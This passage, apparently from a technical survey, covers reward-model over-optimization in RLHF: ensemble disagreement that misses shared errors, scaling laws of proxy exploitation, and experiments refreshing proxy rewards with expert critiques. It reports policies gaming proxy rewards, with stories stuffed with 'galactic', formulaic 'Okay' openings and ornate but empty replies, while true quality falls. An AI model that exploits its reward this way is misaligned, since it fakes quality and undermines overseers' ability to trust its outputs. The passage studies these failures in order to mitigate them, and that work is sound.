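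The automatic cutoff was also far from economical. In the next table, the expert gets a fixed share of the prompts with the highest vote entropy, and the win rate is against the original 1B model:

| Share sent to the expert | Expert labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| About 46% (automatic) | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Each fixed share had only one run, and Singhal and colleagues don't consider the differences in win rate meaningful. But if 15% works about as well as 65%, most of the expert's labels in the main experiment were unnecessary. Otsu's method only looks for a gap in the scores, so it doesn't account for what a label costs or how much it would help.

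AERO also needs more computing than online DPO. For the 1B model, three runs took about 160 GPU-hours instead of 67, but used 110,000 fewer expert labels. Each extra GPU-hour therefore saved nearly 1,200 labels. That is well worth it if a specialist charges $10 per comparison, but not if another language model can supply the labels for almost nothing.

### How a committee can agree and be wrong

Vote entropy measures disagreement, so it can miss errors that all committee members share. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example in which every reward model in an ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user. If every member of such a committee chose that reply, the vote entropy would be zero and AERO would not ask the expert.

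Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose member $j$'s error on a response is $c + u_j$, where $c$ is an error that all members share and $u_j$ is its own, independent of the others. With $J$ members, the variance of the average score's error and the expected disagreement are

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

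The shared error does not appear in the second expression. If both variances are 1, the first expression equals 1.2 with five members, 1.05 with 20 and 1.01 with 100, so adding members soon stops helping. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error can't be found from the members' scores alone, because the same scores would arise if the responses really were that much better or worse. Finding it requires outside evidence, such as an expert's label, or further assumptions.

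Shared errors are likely in both 2026 methods because all the heads take their input from the same language model. AERO's pseudo-label rule keeps the reward model from becoming more confident in a shared error, but doesn't correct it. If all 20 heads prefer wordy replies to some kind of prompt, the expert isn't asked to label those prompts, and the policy learns to be wordy.

Correcting a proxy without bias requires every episode to have some chance of an expert label, but AERO never sends the expert prompts below the cutoff. A trainer could still send a small random sample of these. In the 1B experiment, about 34,000 prompts per run fell below the cutoff. Checking 5% of them would have required 1,700 more labels, an increase of about 6%, and would have provided an estimate of the pseudo-labels' accuracy with a typical error of about one percentage point.

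## Refreshing a proxy reward with expert feedback during training

Random checks can show that the policy has begun to exploit a proxy reward. To remedy this over-optimization, the trainer can pause training, ask the expert to judge the policy's latest responses, update the proxy with those judgments, and resume.

### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how over-optimization develops. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the true reward because human labels would have cost too much. They then trained smaller reward models on this model's choices, optimized language models against these proxies, and tracked both the proxy and true rewards.

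They plotted the true reward against the distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of the initial policy $\pi_0$. In reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the true reward is back where it started, and further training makes the policy worse than it was at the beginning.

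Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ responses gave a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they stayed useful under more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size were little better than guessing. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

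*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point for best-of-$n$ selection and some related methods. If the true reward has risen and then fallen, selecting from more responses will lower it further. The proof doesn't cover every way a policy can change during training.

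Larger models still over-optimize proxy rewards. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model against reward models for creative writing and clinical counseling (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic," whatever the prompt, and about 60% of counseling replies began with "Okay." On a separate counseling benchmark, the policy's score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 while the proxy reward kept rising.

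### What a refresh can add

The 2022 formula predicts how much refreshing should help. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model that has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for responses near the current policy. The total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. Training could also continue for longer, and the highest possible gain with $k$ rounds would be $k$ times that of a single round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

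In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models and a simulated judge. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Training each reward model on the labels from every round so far worked best. Training on only the latest labels still gave much better results than the first round with the same number of labels, so part of the benefit came from labeling newer responses.

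The results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy was most reliable. Policies trained further from an over-optimized version often failed to recover, even with a new reward model, so it is better to stop training before the policy has declined much.

Simply collecting more comparisons at the start brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most on the order of

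$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the trainer allows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. In their experiments over this range, the best true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fit almost as well. The proof assumes that nobody uses information about the true reward to choose which responses to compare. A refresh breaks this assumption, because earlier labels have shaped the policy that writes the new responses.

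Retraining a reward model on known exploits may not be enough to prevent over-optimization. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the habits their policy had learned, then trained a policy on the new reward model. This policy also over-optimized, mostly in different ways. The preference labels came from an automatic judge and the old reward model, so the experiment did not test fresh expert feedback.

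Their own remedy keeps the reward model and, every five training steps, has another language model look for suspicious patterns and write penalties for them. In counseling, this raised the final benchmark score from 3.37 to 3.80. It needs no new expert labels, but it catches only faults that the language model can recognize. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) also avoids new labels. It trains the policy to limit its worst-case regret if the proxy's scores are somewhat wrong. The policy's peak true reward was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO.

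### Short stories and experiment plans

Ye and Benton tested refreshes with a more detailed label, a written critique followed by a score from 0 to 100. A stronger language model acted as the expert, and the proxy was the policy's own model, given grading instructions.

| | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Simulated expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
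| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | Plan the best first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal |
| Training prompts | 500 | About 300 |
| Gain from training on expert scores alone | 39 points | 18 points |

The last row sets the standard for the other methods. If $J$ is the average expert score of a trained policy, the *performance gap recovered* is

$$\frac{J - J_0}{J_{\max} - J_0},$$

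where $J_0$ is the score before training and $J_{\max}$ is the score after training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 of them. Recovering 35% of the gap on stories therefore means a gain of about 14 points. A result of 100% isn't necessarily the best possible, because longer training made the responses too alike and the researchers had to choose where to cut it off.

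Training on the unmodified proxy recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Even these results relied on some expert help, because the expert graded the policy every 50 to 100 steps and the researchers kept the last version before its score fell.

### Refreshing the proxy's instructions

The first method changes only the proxy's grading instructions:

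1. The expert grades a sample of the policy's current responses.
2. The expert model uses ten of these, along with the proxy's own grading, to write a scoring guide, or rubric. It writes 20 candidate rubrics for stories or 10 for plans.
3. The researchers measure how well the proxy agrees with the expert under each rubric, using separate responses, and combine the best three.
4. The policy trains on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
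5. The expert grades 100 new responses. If the average score hasn't clearly fallen, the process continues from step 4. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

On stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert samples, 50 times fewer than direct training used. On plans, it recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer samples, which was no better than the 39% recovered with the unmodified proxy. Performance hardly improved after the first round on either task. Once the policy had trained against the proxy, new instructions usually couldn't restore the proxy's initial agreement with the expert.

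Putting complete graded examples in the instructions was largely ineffective, except on stories, where giving each topic its own examples recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 samples.

Most of the expert's work went into choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimization. A rubric needs only ten graded responses, but comparing the candidates takes 800 graded responses for stories and 960 for plans. Some of these can come from earlier rounds. Checking for over-optimization takes 100 more every 50 steps, or 1,000 over a 500-step run.

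Smaller checks could miss a decline. If the expert's scores vary by 10 points from story to story, the difference between two checks of 100 stories has a typical error of 1.4 points. With 25 stories per check, the error would be 2.8 points, nearly as large as the unmodified proxy's gain on this task.

Ye and Benton also tried to choose more informative responses for the rubrics and examples. They compared random selection with picking the responses on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, or on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither rule improved the proxy's agreement with the expert. Agreement varied more between two sets of instructions written from the same responses than between the averages for the selection rules. The test covered only the five to ten samples that fit into a prompt, so it provides little evidence about uncertainty-driven queries for a reward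 model that trains on thousands of labels.

### Fine-tuning the proxy

Training the proxy on the expert's critiques and scores worked much better:

| Task | Expert samples at the start | Added per refresh | Steps between refreshes | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
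| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

On stories, the method recovered the full gap with 3 times fewer expert samples than direct training, and about 80% of it with up to 20 times fewer. On plans, it recovered the full gap with 10 times fewer samples. Ye and Benton blame the shortfall in the story runs with fewer expert samples mainly on unstable training in later rounds, which better settings might prevent.

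These runs refreshed the proxy at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall, so they needed no samples to decide when to stop. But they needed a large first batch, because fine-tuning the story proxy on only a few samples made it agree with the expert less than it had before any training.

To see what the refreshes contributed, the researchers took the proxy from each round of a story run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the original policy's, and the later proxies' advantage appeared only after several hundred steps of policy training. A test on early stories would therefore have missed the difference. The later proxies were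 also trained on more labels, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of newer labels from the effect of more labels.

### Why critiques worked better than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story proxy to predict the expert's score directly, without the critiques. It had as many labels as the largest run in the table, but the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps of every refresh. Each refresh sharply improved the proxy's agreement with the expert on the latest stories, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

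A written critique narrows down what the proxy should learn. If an inspector only gives the cleaning robot a score of 0.4, the proxy has no direct information about whether the cause was the dirt under the rug, the missing phone or the unlocked door. A critique identifies the cause, and it can teach the proxy to check for dirt under rugs on other nights.

In another test, the researchers showed the proxy the expert's feedback while it wrote its own assessments, removed any that mentioned the feedback, and trained the proxy on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gap whether or not the proxy saw the expert's score as well as the critique, so an expert might be able to write comments without grading anything.

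The score-only proxy gave a number without first writing out any reasoning, so some of the advantage over plain scores may come from the other proxy's reasoning, as in the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues. But in those experiments, reasoning helped only when the reward model had learned from a larger model's explanations, which suggests that the content of the critiques matters too.

### Advantage correlation

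It would save a lot of training to know in advance whether a proxy will help. Ye and Benton derive a measure from what one small policy update does. The update changes the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\text{proxy}}(x,y),$$

where $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is the advantage according to the proxy and $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying each change by the expert's score and adding up gives the change in the average expert score:

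$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{proxy}}\,R_{\text{expert}}] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{proxy}}\,A_{\text{expert}}].$$

The second step works because the proxy's advantages average zero for each prompt, so subtracting the expert's average score changes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviations turns this into the *advantage correlation*,

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{proxy}}A_{\text{expert}}]}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\,\sigma_{\text{expert}}},$$

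which the researchers calculate for each prompt and then average.

If $\rho$ is positive for a prompt, a small enough step should raise the expert's score. But this holds only for the policy's current responses. Suppose a policy writes four kinds of story equally often:

| Story | Expert score | Proxy score | Expert advantage | Proxy advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 70 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
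| Competent but dull | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Incoherent | 30 | 10 | −20 | −40 | 800 |
| Ornate but empty | 40 | 80 | −10 | 30 | −300 |

The correlation between the proxy's and the expert's scores is 0.43, and training at first raises the expert's score, mainly by making incoherent stories less common. Once those are gone, the correlation among the other three kinds is −0.79, although the expert and the proxy still score each story as they did before. If training continues until every story is ornate but empty, the expert's average score falls from 50 to 40.

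In the experiments, expert scores sometimes fell even while the measured correlation was positive. When the researchers compared predictions of this kind with what happened in training, the predictions nearly always pointed to an improvement, even when the expert's score was falling. In one sharp drop, a prediction correctly pointed to a decline but greatly underestimated its size. One possible reason is that incoherence, invented details or excessive length can suddenly ruin a policy's responses, which an estimate based on small steps doesn't capture.

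The correlation is more useful for choosing between similar proxies than for comparing different methods. Rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better policies, but proxies with graded examples could have a high correlation and still lead to over-optimization sooner than rubrics did. Measuring the correlation accurately also takes about 1,000 expert samples.

### From simulated experts to human ones

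Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Results varied noticeably between runs with the same data but different random seeds, though less than they varied between methods. Small differences, such as 35% against 39% on plans, therefore mean little.

The simulated experts' repeated scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points, but one language model is probably still more consistent than a group of people with different tastes. The same model both supplied the feedback and measured the final results, as in the experiments of Asghari and colleagues.

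The savings could still leave too much work for people. The smaller of the two runs on plans used at least 4,500 critiques, counting the first batch and one refresh. If each took a researcher half an hour, the total would be 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

### When the expert can't judge

Refreshing a proxy assumes that the expert's judgment is right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for some of the research that AI developers hope to automate, because the tasks have no clear criteria for success and human judgment of them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a test on today's models reveals about a more capable successor.

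Suppose an expert is combining evidence from ten studies, each with an even chance of missing a dangerous flaw in an AI system. If the studies are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 cases. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all fail when it is, the chance that all ten miss the flaw is at least 10%. An expert who doesn't notice the shared assumption will be far too confident, even if every study is sound on its own terms.

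New feedback from such an expert wouldn't correct the policy. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Later work exposes errors of judgment in many fields, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

Ye and Benton limit their claim to tasks that experts can judge well but not often enough. Writing experiment plans may only partly fit this description, because a reviewer can spot a missing control group more easily than predict which experiment will be most informative. Running the planned experiment would give better evidence, but each plan covers about a week of work, so each label would take far more work to get.

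Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents on tasks that experts can't judge reliably. The first is to train on related tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill to carry over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing new ones. It is hard to know whether the skill has carried over, since that requires judging the new tests. The second is to break a hard question into parts that people can judge, or to have two AI systems debate it. Some parts would still require difficult judgments, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

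They also propose experiments on completed research projects whose results came out after a model's training cutoff. They could then check the agent's conclusions against the known results, even where a reviewer could not tell from the agent's work whether it was right.
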